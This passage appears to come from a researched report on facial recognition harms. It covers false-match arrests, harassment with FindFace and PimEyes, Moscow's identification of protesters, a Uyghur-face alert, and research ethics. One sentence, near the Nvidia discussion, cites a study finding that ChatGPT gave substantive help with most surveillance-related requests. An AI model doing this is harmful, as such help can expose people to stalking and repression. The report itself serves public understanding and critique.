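In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida counted Dillon as one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. The clearest racial pattern is in Detroit, where all three known victims were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan. Nearly all the searches that Detroit's police ran in the first half of 2020 were for Black people, so even software with equal error rates would be expected to produce three Black victims out of three. The pattern alone therefore does not show that the software was worse at recognising Black people, but it does show that Black people bear the risk when police use the technology in this way.

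The true national total is probably higher, because a case is counted only if the suspect finds out about the search, which police often don't disclose, and then proves their innocence. Lipps and Osorio could do so because they had evidence that they were somewhere else. Somebody without an alibi, or without a lawyer who asks the right questions, may never be cleared. People charged after a match and a line-up also face pressure to plead guilty, as Insurance Journal notes, and an innocent person who does so is recorded as a correct arrest. Others may prefer to forget the arrest once prosecutors drop the charges.

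Nobody publishes how many searches American police run, or how many lead to an arrest. Fifteen wrongful arrests could therefore come from a very low error rate across a huge number of searches, or from a much higher error rate with most of the errors going unnoticed.

### Was the software at fault?

The police blame the investigation rather than the technology. Dillon's suit also names the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the search system that police across Florida share. The office replied, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), that its training presents facial recognition as "an investigative tool only", that results "are never 'matches'", and that liability "rests solely with" any officer who made an arrest because of a result alone. Suppliers can also point to their own warnings. DataWorks Plus, which sold Detroit its search system, had told the city in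 its sales documents that some pictures might be "unsearchable" unless the angle and lighting were corrected.

This reply is right about the immediate cause, since an hour or two of ordinary detective work would probably have prevented each of these arrests. Rank One's algorithm also never singled out Williams as the thief. It ranked him ninth on a list bound to consist mostly or entirely of innocent people, and a police analyst chose him from it.

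But the system's design made that choice possible. Two algorithms each returned 243 images for a picture in which most of the face was hidden, while the FBI's system returned none. The FBI searched a different collection of photographs, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a search can return no candidates. Suppliers could make their software reject stills this poor, or warn the user when a newer photograph of the same candidate has failed to match. Detroit now requires its staff to report such photographs on a form, which the software could fill in automatically.

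The arrests are weaker evidence about accuracy, because they cannot show how often searches find the right person or whether one algorithm is better than another. NEC's software, for instance, correctly left Williams off its list of 243 images, but nobody has established whether any of those images showed the thief.

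## Deliberate use against women, protesters and minorities

The detectives who arrested Robert Williams and Angela Lipps wanted to catch a thief, but a face search led them to the wrong person. In other cases, the software has correctly identified people its users meant to harm.

Developers tend to describe such cases as misuse. How well the word fits depends on what the seller offered the product for.

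| Class | What happens | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | The customer does something that the seller's terms or stated purpose rule out | Harassing women through FindFace and PimEyes |
| Intended use | The customer does what the seller supplied the product to do | Finding protesters with Moscow's street and metro cameras |
| Purpose-built function | The developer builds a feature whose ordinary working is the harm | An alert for Uyghur faces |

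### FindFace in 2016

When NtechLab released FindFace in February 2016, it said that finding strangers' VKontakte profiles would help people make friends. The app became popular in March, after the software engineer Andrei Mima described using it to find two women. They had asked him to photograph them on a St Petersburg street six years earlier, but he had never got their contact details. In early April the artist Egor Tsvetkov photographed passengers on the city's metro and found their profiles, to show how invasive the app was.

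Three days after the press covered Tsvetkov's project, users of Dvach, an anonymous Russian message board, began identifying women who had appeared in pornography or on a website advertising prostitution. They copied the women's VKontakte pages and sent messages about the women to their families and friends, according to Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016). The harassers claimed to be acting out of moral outrage and called the women "corrupt and deceptive". VKontakte banned the harassers' group after another online community complained.

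Maxim Perlin, FindFace's founder, said he could not stop people using the service like this, but offered to help trace those responsible. He could have limited searches to people who had agreed to be found, or closed the site. The company did close it to the public in September 2018, to offer "solutions tailored for government and business", according to Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019).

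The Dvach campaign was a misuse of an app for making friends. But Mima and the harassers used FindFace for the same task, identifying women who had not told them their names. The cases differed in what they did with the results, which FindFace could not detect.

The harassment continued after FindFace closed. In 2019 two other developers opened a similar site, FindClone, and Dvach users again searched for women in pornography and escort advertisements, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*. Some users offered their leftover searches to anyone who posted a face. One face belonged to a teenager with a rainbow backpack who had given an interview at a demonstration.

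A Russian feminist who had received death threats told AlgorithmWatch that people who wanted to hurt women would have identified them years ago without face search, and that it could also expose criminals. Her first claim is plausible for a determined stalker, but less so for people who gave away searches because their subscriptions were about to expire. Cheap and easy searching probably drew in some people who would not otherwise have made the effort.

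### What PimEyes forbids and what it checks

PimEyes has a clearer rule than FindFace had. Its terms describe any search for another person as "strictly prohibited", but CNN's *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool* found in 2021 that nothing on the site prevented such searches.

The same year, the *Washington Post* described a collage that a user of the message board 4chan had posted under the title "Complete Exposure" and a woman's name. It included her home address, her driving licence and a photograph of her in the classroom where she taught. The newspaper could not establish whether PimEyes had found all the pictures or whether they all showed the same woman. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the article, PimEyes's director at the time said the company was not to blame, because such forums also show people how to hurt someone with Google, "a car, or just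 a plate". Giorgi Gobronidze, who bought the site that December and later compared it to a gun, told the *New York Times*, "We're just a tool provider."

PimEyes does have safeguards, and reporters have tested several of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| A box that users tick | To confirm that they are following the rules | The company did not check whose face it was |
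| Opt-out | To hide a person's pictures from search results | More than 100 results a month after PimEyes accepted a woman's request |
| Block on children's faces, added in 2023 | To stop searches for minors | It stopped a search for one child star but let through a search for her twin |

The woman who opted out was Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer. At 19 she had gone to an abusive audition for a pornographic film, and she did not know pictures from it were online until she tried PimEyes. The site offered to exclude them from its public results if she bought a plan for $89.99 to $299.99 a month, which she called "essentially extortion". Gobronidze disagreed. He pointed to a free deletion tool, which the site did not advertise prominently, and showed that the company had refunded her.

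Scarlett also used the free opt-out, and in April 2022 PimEyes confirmed that it had removed her potential results. When the *New York Times* searched for her with her permission a month later, the explicit pictures still appeared, according to the Star Tribune reprint. Gobronidze said that an opt-out hides only pictures that closely resemble the ones a person submits, so people have to repeat it with different photographs.

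To opt out, Scarlett had to send PimEyes a scan of her government ID, while a stranger who wanted to search for her only had to tick a box. Gobronidze's objection that checking users would mean collecting more personal data is hard to accept, because PimEyes already collected identity documents from people trying to opt out. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies privacy at Cornell University, called the tick-box "absurd" without such a check.

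An identity check would carry some risk, since a leak could expose people who had searched for intimate pictures of themselves. It would also end some uses that many people would defend. One technology executive told the *New York Times* that he used PimEyes to identify people who harassed him on Twitter under false names but with real photographs. Still, PimEyes already has the technology to enforce its own rule by comparing each uploaded face with a verified picture of the account holder (one-to-one matching). Gobronidze said that most of the company's income came from people paying for help with pictures of themselves. If so, its main customers could carry on much as before.

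The block on children's faces shows that PimEyes can change its product when it wants to. Gobronidze described the block as part of a "no harm policy", according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). He said it worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers. In the newspaper's test, the search that was not blocked returned dozens of childhood pictures with links to their sources, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches*.

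PimEyes handled about 118,000 searches a day in 2023. If one in 1,000 came from someone trying to stalk or harass a person (an invented share, for illustration), that would be 118 searches a day, or about 43,000 a year. All of them would be misuse under the company's terms, but that would not protect the people in the pictures.

### Moscow's cameras

NtechLab already had a government customer when it withdrew FindFace from the public. Moscow had announced in 2017 that it was connecting more than 3,000 of its 160,000 cameras to a facial recognition system. During the 2018 football World Cup, NtechLab's software ran on about 500 cameras and led to the detention of about 180 people in several cities, according to the head of Rostec, a state-owned defence company that became part-owner of NtechLab that year.

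On 21 April 2021, supporters of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny rallied in Moscow. Police made few arrests that day but detained people later. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counted at least 454 detentions after protests in 2021, 363 of them over the April rally. The group had counted 219 in 2018, most of them isolated cases.

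One of those detained was Artem Pugachev, a student. Police woke him in his dormitory four days after the rally and held him for two days, and a court then sentenced him to ten days' detention. In court he watched the evidence, a recording from an ordinary city camera of people streaming down a street. The recording froze when he turned his face towards the lens.

A recording does not prove that police used facial recognition, because an officer might know a well-known activist by sight. OVD-Info found only six lower-court decisions from 2021 that mentioned the technology, and in four of them the defence brought it up. The indirect evidence is stronger. Police were suddenly finding large numbers of people who were not public figures, and some officers told them how they had been found. Some case files also contained similarity percentages, including 77.87% for Dmitry Ivanov, an activist who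 had been wearing a medical mask.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its police began to stop people before they could protest. Masri's Reuters investigation, *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, cites OVD-Info's count of at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro, and all but one said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Police held them for between 10 minutes and 18 hours, and prosecutors charged none of them.

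Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in a Moscow square in May 2022 with a home-made poster that included the words "Peace to Ukraine". A little over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest, released him, and stopped him again on his way home. They detained him in the metro again in June, August and September. He said that in September they kept him in handcuffs overnight and used a stun gun on him. He then left the country with his family.

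Moscow's system also makes mistakes. *Russia*, a 2021 statement by the international campaign group Human Rights Watch, reports that the system led police to detain Sergey Mezhuyev in October 2020. Mezhuyev said it had matched him to a rough sketch of a suspect. More accurate software might have prevented his detention, but it would not have helped Chernyshov, whom the cameras recognised correctly every time.

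Moscow also uses the same cameras to find wanted criminal suspects, and the city's authorities said that in July 2021 the metro system had detected 221 of them. But even searches for missing people can do harm. A Russian lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that husbands had reported their wives missing after the women fled from them, and that police had then used Moscow's cameras to trace the women, even when a woman or her lawyer had asked the police not to look for her.

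### The suppliers and their answers

For several years NtechLab was the only publicly known supplier of Moscow's facial recognition system. In 2022 Elektronnaya Moskva, a city-owned company, published four maintenance contracts worth nearly 800 million roubles, about $13.4 million. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022) reports that the contracts listed four products.

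| Developer | Other evidence of a link | Answer to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| NtechLab | Moscow named it as a metro supplier in 2021 | The metro no longer used its software as of 2022, and a confidentiality agreement covered the rest |
| VisionLabs | Moscow's transport department said in 2022 that the metro's video system used its technology | It supplied the city through a third party and knew of no use in the metro except for paying fares |
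| Tevian | Moscow named it as a metro supplier in 2021 | None |
| Synesis, from Belarus | Its website had a page about its founder's work for the metro | None |

The city's IT department said that all four algorithms analysed every video stream at the same time and a formula combined their results. Nobody can therefore trace an arrest made using the city's cameras to one company, and a supplier can't easily argue that police relied only on its competitors. The evidence about the metro is less complete because Reuters could not determine which products besides VisionLabs' were part of the metro's video system.

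In July 2023 the EU sanctioned NtechLab and Tevian for "providing technical or material support for serious human rights violations", in the words of the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023). It also sanctioned Moscow's police, its IT department and Elektronnaya Moskva. The sanctions were a decision by governments, and no court had tried the companies. After Navalny died in prison in February 2024, police used the system again to detain at least 19 people whom the cameras had identified at commemorations, including a woman who had laid flowers, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024).

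Agence Europe's *EU sanctions 18 individuals and five entities responsible for human rights violations* quotes the EU as saying that those responsible had "misused facial recognition technology". This is fair as a moral judgement, but Moscow's police used the live system for its intended purpose, which is to find people on a watchlist, and they broke no known condition of sale.

NtechLab added in its reply that the customer manages the software independently. This is the strongest version of its defence, because the police chose the names, and the same software would have served the public if they had listed violent criminals. But NtechLab almost certainly foresaw how else the police would use it. In 2019 Gadzhi Saidov, one of FindClone's developers, told a journalist he was unlikely to sell his software to the Russian state because the state would use it against political opponents rather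 than criminals. After the arrests of 2021, a developer that kept supporting the system could already see how the police were using it.

Some of the people who improved the software had no such warning. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that NtechLab and Tevian hired workers in countries including India, Pakistan and Turkey through Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks. One task offered $0.50 for five photographs from workers of African, Latin American or Asian descent. Such photographs could make the software's error rates more equal across ethnic groups, but could also make a surveillance system better at finding people. Toloka said that only its Russian subsidiary had a contract with the two companies.

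### An alert for Uyghur faces

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-west China. In December 2020 IPVM revealed a confidential test report, dated 8 January 2018, that it had found on the website of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It described a trial in which Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and other equipment, and Megvii supplied the facial recognition software. Megvii's software passed tests of a "Uyghur alert", listed among its "basic functions", and of a function for determining a person's ethnicity.

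Huawei deleted the file after IPVM asked about it. The company said this was "simply a test" with no real-world use and that it supplied only general-purpose products. It later added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story slander.

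The report is good evidence that the alert function existed, because Huawei's own staff had checked it. It is not evidence that Megvii's software led to a particular arrest, because it named no place where anyone had used the alert. Other evidence also weakens Huawei's claim that this was only a test. *Huawei worked on several surveillance systems promoted to identify ethnicity, documents show* (Dou and Harwell, 2020) describes marketing documents for other products that Huawei had worked on with security contractors. Some of these documents advertised the ability to identify ethnicity. IPVM had separately identified a dozen Chinese police departments using software that detected Uyghur faces, though not necessarily Megvii's.

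Software that alerts police to Uyghur faces is facial analysis, not facial recognition, and it can cause harm without being misused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 Uyghurs and 99,000 other people pass a camera. A weak version flags 80% of the Uyghurs and 1% of the others, or 800 and 990 people. A better version flags 99% of the Uyghurs and 0.1% of the others, or 990 and 99 people. The improvement spares 891 people from being mislabelled, but it exposes another 190 Uyghurs, none of them suspected of anything, to the police.

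Megvii could reply that software can label ethnicity for harmless reasons, and academic researchers have published papers on classifying Uyghur faces. But a police alert differs from a researcher's label because it singles out one minority and notifies someone whenever a member of that minority appears. Responding to such an alert is not misuse, because the officer is using the function as its name suggests.

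The companies that supplied parts to these systems have a better claim to neutrality. Nvidia's chips powered the Huawei and Megvii test, and NtechLab and VisionLabs also used them. The same chips run most other kinds of artificial intelligence, and Nvidia told Reuters that it could not track every later use of its products. The question now extends to chatbots. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with most of the surveillance-related requests it was given.

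### The Xinjiang police app and a correction

Human Rights Watch made a different accusation against Megvii in May 2019, and later withdrew it. The group had obtained an app that connects officials in Xinjiang to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database of information about residents that flags people for police to investigate. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app.

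The app instructed officials to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "for too long" or had a relative with a new phone number. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. At some checkpoints, the system picked people out by their identity cards, phones or faces, and could send officers instructions to question or arrest them. These findings appear in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, which cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

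Human Rights Watch found that the app treated some peaceful religious activities as suspicious, but that most of the behaviour it flagged had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, and that the system appeared to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. The app's own facial recognition function did not detect Uyghurs. It checked whether a person's face matched the photograph on an identity document, as a border gate does. Like Moscow's cameras, this was an intended use, and it shows that even one-to-one matching can serve repression when it is part of a repressive system.

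The original report said this function came from Face++, Megvii's service. According to Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*, Megvii replied that it had no relationship with the platform and did not understand why its technology might be in the app. Megvii did have a contract with the state-owned group whose subsidiary had built the app, but for other purposes, such as paying bills and unlocking phones.

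In June, Human Rights Watch published a correction. It had confirmed that the Face++ code in the app's log-in screen did not work and concluded that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" on the app, as South China Morning Post's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app* reported. Finding a company's code in a product does not show that the code ran or that the company took part. Megvii was therefore right about the app, but the correction does not affect the Uyghur alert, which rests on a different document that IPVM found 18 months later.

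### Naming masked officers

The seller's terms do not settle which uses were wrong. In 2025, activists led by Dominick Skinner used PimEyes to help identify masked officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. They published a list of the officers' names and photographs. PimEyes's terms prohibited this, just as they prohibited a search for an actress by someone who wants to shame her.

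In her letter to Gobronidze, Senator Blackburn wrote that the activists were endangering officers and their families. The list contained no addresses, but Skinner had acknowledged that a name is enough to find more personal information about someone. Blackburn also cited a Department of Homeland Security claim that assaults on ICE officers had risen by nearly 700%, but she gave no underlying numbers and did not show that face searches had led to any of the assaults. She asked PimEyes how it enforced its ban on searching for other people, and what it would do about stalkers who might receive its alerts about new pictures of their victims.

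Blackburn's questions about stalking would apply to any victim. But she did not object to face search itself, and agreed that it could help to find dangerous offenders "in the carefully trained hands of law enforcement". ICE officers were themselves scanning people's faces with Mobile Fortify. The activists' supporters can argue that officers who use force on the public's behalf should be identifiable, and that masks prevent this. Blackburn's supporters can argue that the activists gave the officers no chance to defend themselves and could not control what others did with the names.

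Russians had faced the same disagreement in July 2019, after riot police beat people demonstrating in Moscow for democratic elections. Activists posted the names and VKontakte profiles of officers in photographs of the beatings, and the head of a research group suggested the activists had used FindClone. Several officers complained of threats. A few days later, a website began naming the protesters in the same way.

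Gobronidze has not applied his rule evenly either. He told the *New York Times* that he approved of using PimEyes to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, although his terms allowed users to search only for themselves. He was judging those searches by their purpose, as most people do, but purpose alone is an unreliable guide, since the men who exposed Russian actresses also claimed a moral purpose. Their targets were private individuals who held no power over them, unlike riot police or immigration officers.

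Even someone searching for a defensible reason can identify the wrong person. In March 2022, the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess tried to identify a woman who had repeated Russian claims about the war in a video posted by Russia's embassy in London. He publicly named a different woman in the Russian town of Magadan, partly on the basis of a PimEyes result. He corrected himself, but AlgorithmWatch found that her picture was still in the thread.

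## What researchers and the public think

In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, artificial intelligence and computer vision (the study of software that interprets images) about the ethics of their field. Their answers help to show what people who develop the technology expect others to do with it, which matters because a developer who expects a harm has a weaker excuse than one taken by surprise. The answers can't settle whether a tool is neutral or who is to blame for a harm, since a majority can be wrong about both. Public opinion is also relevant to the developers' defence, because Amazon's Werner Vogels said that society should decide where facial recognition is acceptable.

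### The *Nature* survey

Of the 480 researchers, 71% said that biometric studies of vulnerable groups were or might be unethical, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*. About a quarter accepted such studies if the people studied had consented. More than 40% wanted to ban real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition, and very few thought the technology needed no further regulation.

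Most respondents' views depended on how the technology was used. They were fairly comfortable with phone unlocking, airport identity checks and police forensic work. They were less comfortable with employers using it in hiring, companies tracking people in public, and individuals looking up strangers, which is the service PimEyes sells. This partly supports the developers' defence, since the researchers agreed that the technology has good and bad uses. Several of the rules they favoured, such as requiring police to have probable cause, would also apply to users rather than developers.

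The researchers were more lenient about their own work. Only 193 of them (40%) said scientists need specific informed consent from the people whose faces they use, and nearly 20% thought scientists should be free to use any photograph they find online, according to ID Tech Wire.

A random sample of 480 researchers would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. But the respondents chose whether to answer the survey, and researchers who worry about ethics may have been more likely to do so. Two thirds of the respondents were from Europe and North America, so at most a third came from everywhere else, including China, where scientists did much of the disputed research.

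Some respondents argued that research is separate from its applications. This extends the dual-use defence from companies that sell products to scientists who publish methods. Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at MIT, answered that anyone who designs a facial recognition algorithm for medicine without considering how police might use it is "being negligent". Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

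### Papers on recognising Uyghur faces

People had already argued about research and its applications over a paper that a Wiley journal published online in 2018. Its five authors, four in China and one at Curtin University in Australia, used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at a university in north-east China, according to Coda Story. They looked for the parts of a face that best reveal ethnicity and settled on a T-shaped area around the eyes, nose and mouth. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* gives the best accuracy as 78%. Random guessing among three equal groups would be right 33% of the time.

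The paper drew little attention until May 2019, when a PhD student, Os Keyes, posted its abstract on Twitter. The journal's editor, Witold Pedrycz, replied that facial recognition would have positive and negative effects "like other technologies", and that he and the publisher, Wiley, did not support any "unexpected malicious purposes". That November, Wiley said the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that the field gained from studying people who were not white.

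Wiley's last point doesn't fit this paper, though it is a good argument for some research, since software trained on too few kinds of face makes more mistakes. The paper described the facial areas it had identified as "not suitable for general face recognition", so its result would not have helped a phone recognise its Uyghur owner. A harmful use was also foreseeable, because the paper mentioned border control and public security as applications of face recognition, and Chinese companies were already selling police software that detected Uyghur faces.

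Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium, and Jack Poulson, a former Google employee, wrote to the editor and publisher to object to the paper. Moreau told the Internet Health Report (2022) that because suppliers were openly selling products that tag Uyghurs in video, nobody could defend the paper by saying that "technology can be used for different things" and that its authors meant no harm. He told IPVM that seeing technology as neutral in this way was "moral disengagement".

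Moreau's argument holds even if the neutrality thesis is true, because it depends on what the authors could foresee. It is weaker as an argument that the paper caused harm, because Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the paper's findings, and the companies had working products without it. The authors may have been wrong to offer this help even if nobody used it, but that is a lesser wrong than contributing to someone's detention.

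Curtin University investigated and concluded in 2021 that its former professor, Wanquan Liu, had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approval. The consent form had not told the students that the study was about identifying ethnic groups. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley had issued an expression of concern in September 2020, according to The Jakarta Post (2021), and it later removed Curtin's name from the paper. In March 2024, the journal updated its warning in *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) but did not announce a retraction. The journal cited doubts about the photographs. The authors said they had taken them in 2014, but pictures from the same collection had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper.

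By 2022 Yves Moreau had asked about a dozen journals to investigate around 60 articles and had obtained eight retractions, seven of them for papers on DNA profiling and one for a paper on ethnic facial recognition. His website now puts the total at 40. The editors of *Human Genetics* cited doubts about consent when they retracted a study of DNA from across China in December 2021 (The Intercept, 2021). The engineering association IEEE retracted another study that used the Dalian students' faces, partly because its authors would not say whether the students had consented.

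These publishers accepted that scientists need consent, a narrower principle than Moreau's. That principle alone would let a journal publish the same Uyghur study if the students had signed a better form. Moreau argues that people in Xinjiang cannot refuse freely, so no form would be enough. He doesn't oppose all such research, however. According to the Einstein Foundation (2023), which gave him an award for his campaign, he accepts that DNA databases save lives and can help catch criminals.

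Scientific exchange can also link researchers to police surveillance. In 2018 Jain was on the advisory board of a biometrics conference in Xinjiang's capital, where researchers from Xinjiang's police college and university presented a way to find religious "extremist" text hidden in images. In 2019 Imperial College London dropped the Chinese company DeepGlint as a sponsor of a facial recognition competition after Coda Story reported that DeepGlint advertised Uyghur detection to police. The organiser said he hadn't known, though he could easily have found out, because DeepGlint had advertised the feature on its own Chinese website.

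### How programmers of a deepfake tool reason

Programmers seldom explain at length how they think about harm that others do with their code. Some of the best evidence comes from deepfakes, a related technology that raises a similar problem. Deepfakes are videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. According to a 2019 study, 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people who developed, supported or used an open-source deepfake tool, whose code anyone may copy and change.

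Several of the project's leaders gave the same defence as the facial recognition companies. One said blaming the project would be like blaming "the people that make the paint and the canvas", and others compared it to Photoshop. Some thought the technology was inevitable, so closing the project would only send users to a competitor. The leaders also said they could not control how people used the code because of its open-source licence, although they had chosen that licence.

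In practice, the leaders did try to influence users by banning people who asked for help with making pornography. One participant thought built-in restrictions would stop many others, because most people who wanted pornography lacked the skill to remove them. If he was right, the design affects how much harm people do, even though a determined programmer could get round the restrictions.

One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the tool for pornography. He said he tried not to read those details because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software. This is only one person's account, but it shows another way a developer can end up knowing little about misuse.

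Another participant pointed out that deepfake apps can block nude images if they process pictures on a company's server, but an open-source project can't enforce such a block. AWS, Clearview and PimEyes run searches on their own servers, so they can't use the programmers' best excuse, that the code is no longer under their control.

All 11 participants were men, and Widder and colleagues chose the project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. The researchers warn against generalising from it to other open-source communities. Still, no company owned the project, so some programmers evidently believe that software is just a tool even when they have little to sell.

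### What computer-vision papers are for

If computer-vision research were neutral, favouring no particular use, one might expect its papers to cover many subjects, such as tumours, crops and galaxies as well as people. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tested this in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), using more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published the study in 2025.

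Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each technology extracted.

| What the technology analyses | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
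| Other information about people | 1% | 5% |
| Not specified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that people would keep control of the data about them, though the papers rarely discussed where data would go.

For the whole collection, Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents by computer for words they took as signs of surveillance. In the 1990s, these "surveillance patents" cited 50% of the papers that had any patent citation. In the 2010s, they cited 79%, and the number of papers they cited had risen more than fivefold. Much of that rise came from the growth of the field. The number of papers with any patent citation went from 664 to 2,327, so even at a constant 50%, the number linked to surveillance would have grown 3.5-fold.

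The main objection is that the study defines surveillance very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. The word list includes "surveillance" and "prison", but also "hand", "office", "street", "man" and "pedestrian". A patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count, and one that contains the phrase "on the other hand" might too. The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, such as "store". But if 10% of the patents containing a word used it in an irrelevant sense, a check of ten would miss the problem about 35% of the time.

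The 79% is therefore better evidence that patents increasingly mention people and their surroundings than that they increasingly enable spying. The hand count is more reliable because people read the documents, but it too includes harmless technology, such as software that follows a player's hands in a game. Many patents also never become products.

Kalluri and colleagues conclude that computer vision is not "merely a neutral pursuit of knowledge". Their evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that the field concentrates on analysing people and its researchers know this. The study counted only what appeared in the papers and patents themselves, not uses that other people thought of later. Computer-vision researchers can still argue that analysing people has good uses, but they can hardly claim to be surprised that their work is used on people.

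The researchers also found that many documents called people "objects". One patent referred to "objects such as people and vehicles". Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that this wording makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. That is plausible, though "object" is also a standard term for anything software picks out of an image, so its use does not prove that an author was hiding something.

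### What the public accepts

Americans support facial recognition somewhat more than they used to. Morning Consult (2025) polled about 2,000 registered voters in August 2025 and found that 48% supported its use, up from 42% in June 2019. Two samples of that size would rarely differ by six points by chance. Support grew most among Republicans, white voters, young people and those in richer households.

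People's views of facial recognition depend heavily on who is using it. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of American adults trusted police to use it responsibly, 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers, according to Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use*. Developers who say that responsibility lies with the user might find some support in these differences, but most respondents did not trust technology companies to use it responsibly either.

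A 2019 survey of 4,109 adults in Britain found that 55% wanted the government to restrict police use of facial recognition, and 29% were uncomfortable with police using it in any circumstances. These figures, from the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*, predate the Metropolitan Police's regular deployments. Among all adults, 46% wanted a right to opt out, compared with 56% of people from minority ethnic groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2019), a British research body, said in its report on the survey that most people supported facial recognition where it had a clear public benefit and suitable safeguards.

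The gap over opting out shows why majority support is a poor answer to complaints about unequal errors, since people who seldom face false matches can outvote those who face them most often. Popular uses can also do harm. The Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022) reports that majorities across racial and ethnic groups favoured police using facial recognition to monitor protests. Some respondents may have been thinking of riots, but Moscow's police used the same capability to detain peaceful demonstrators.

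Polls are relevant to the claim that society should decide. A majority in Britain wants restrictions, which supports the developers who asked for laws but not those who wanted to be left alone.

### Thirty people discuss police AI

For a study published in August 2026, Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day to discuss 13 uses of AI in policing, with particular attention to racial bias. Small mixed groups rated each use as low, medium or unacceptable risk.

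All three groups that rated live facial recognition called it a medium risk, meaning that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend called it unacceptable, because they objected to the idea itself, however well the software worked.

Most groups would accept live facial recognition for serious crime but not for minor offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted police to be open about who was on the watchlist and where the cameras were, and to check both the watchlist and the software for bias. London's police do not meet all of these conditions, since they most often arrest people for theft and related offences.

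The workshop participants were not a representative sample of the public, since the organisers recruited them mainly through a police programme on racial inequality and half worked for the police. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that the police's efforts to explain live facial recognition had also shaped the discussion. The workshop took place before Essex Police stopped its deployments over unequal results.

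Most of the conditions the participants set would apply to the police. But the participants also wanted the racial bias in the system reduced, and it is mainly the developer's job to fix the part that comes from the software.

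## How companies, lawmakers and courts responded

On 22 May 2018, the ACLU and its allies wrote to Jeff Bezos rather than to the police forces using Rekognition. In the letter, which Human Rights Watch published, the 41 signatories demanded that Amazon take the product "off the table for governments". Amazon had given government customers product support and offered them free consulting, asked police for their views on new features, and signed a secrecy agreement with one force. It had also advertised Rekognition for monitoring "people of interest" and for use with body cameras. A company that helps its customers use a product to this extent cannot easily claim that it has no part in how they use it.

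In their letter, the groups objected to police following protesters and immigrants, which a more accurate product would help them do better. The letter did not mention false matches. The groups also wrote that Amazon "imposes no meaningful restrictions" on governments. Amazon did require customers to obey the law, but that rule did little to restrict them where hardly any law covered facial recognition.

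### Amazon's employees

In June 2018 more than 100 Amazon workers signed a letter to Bezos, according to Privacy SOS's *Amazon workers demand the company stop selling face surveillance tech to police*. They asked him to:

- stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement
- stop providing computing to Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration agency ICE used for deportations
- list which law enforcement agencies used Amazon's services, and how.

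More than 450 employees eventually supported the letter, according to Privacy International's *Amazon employees protest Amazon’s failure to adequately consider human impacts of its*.

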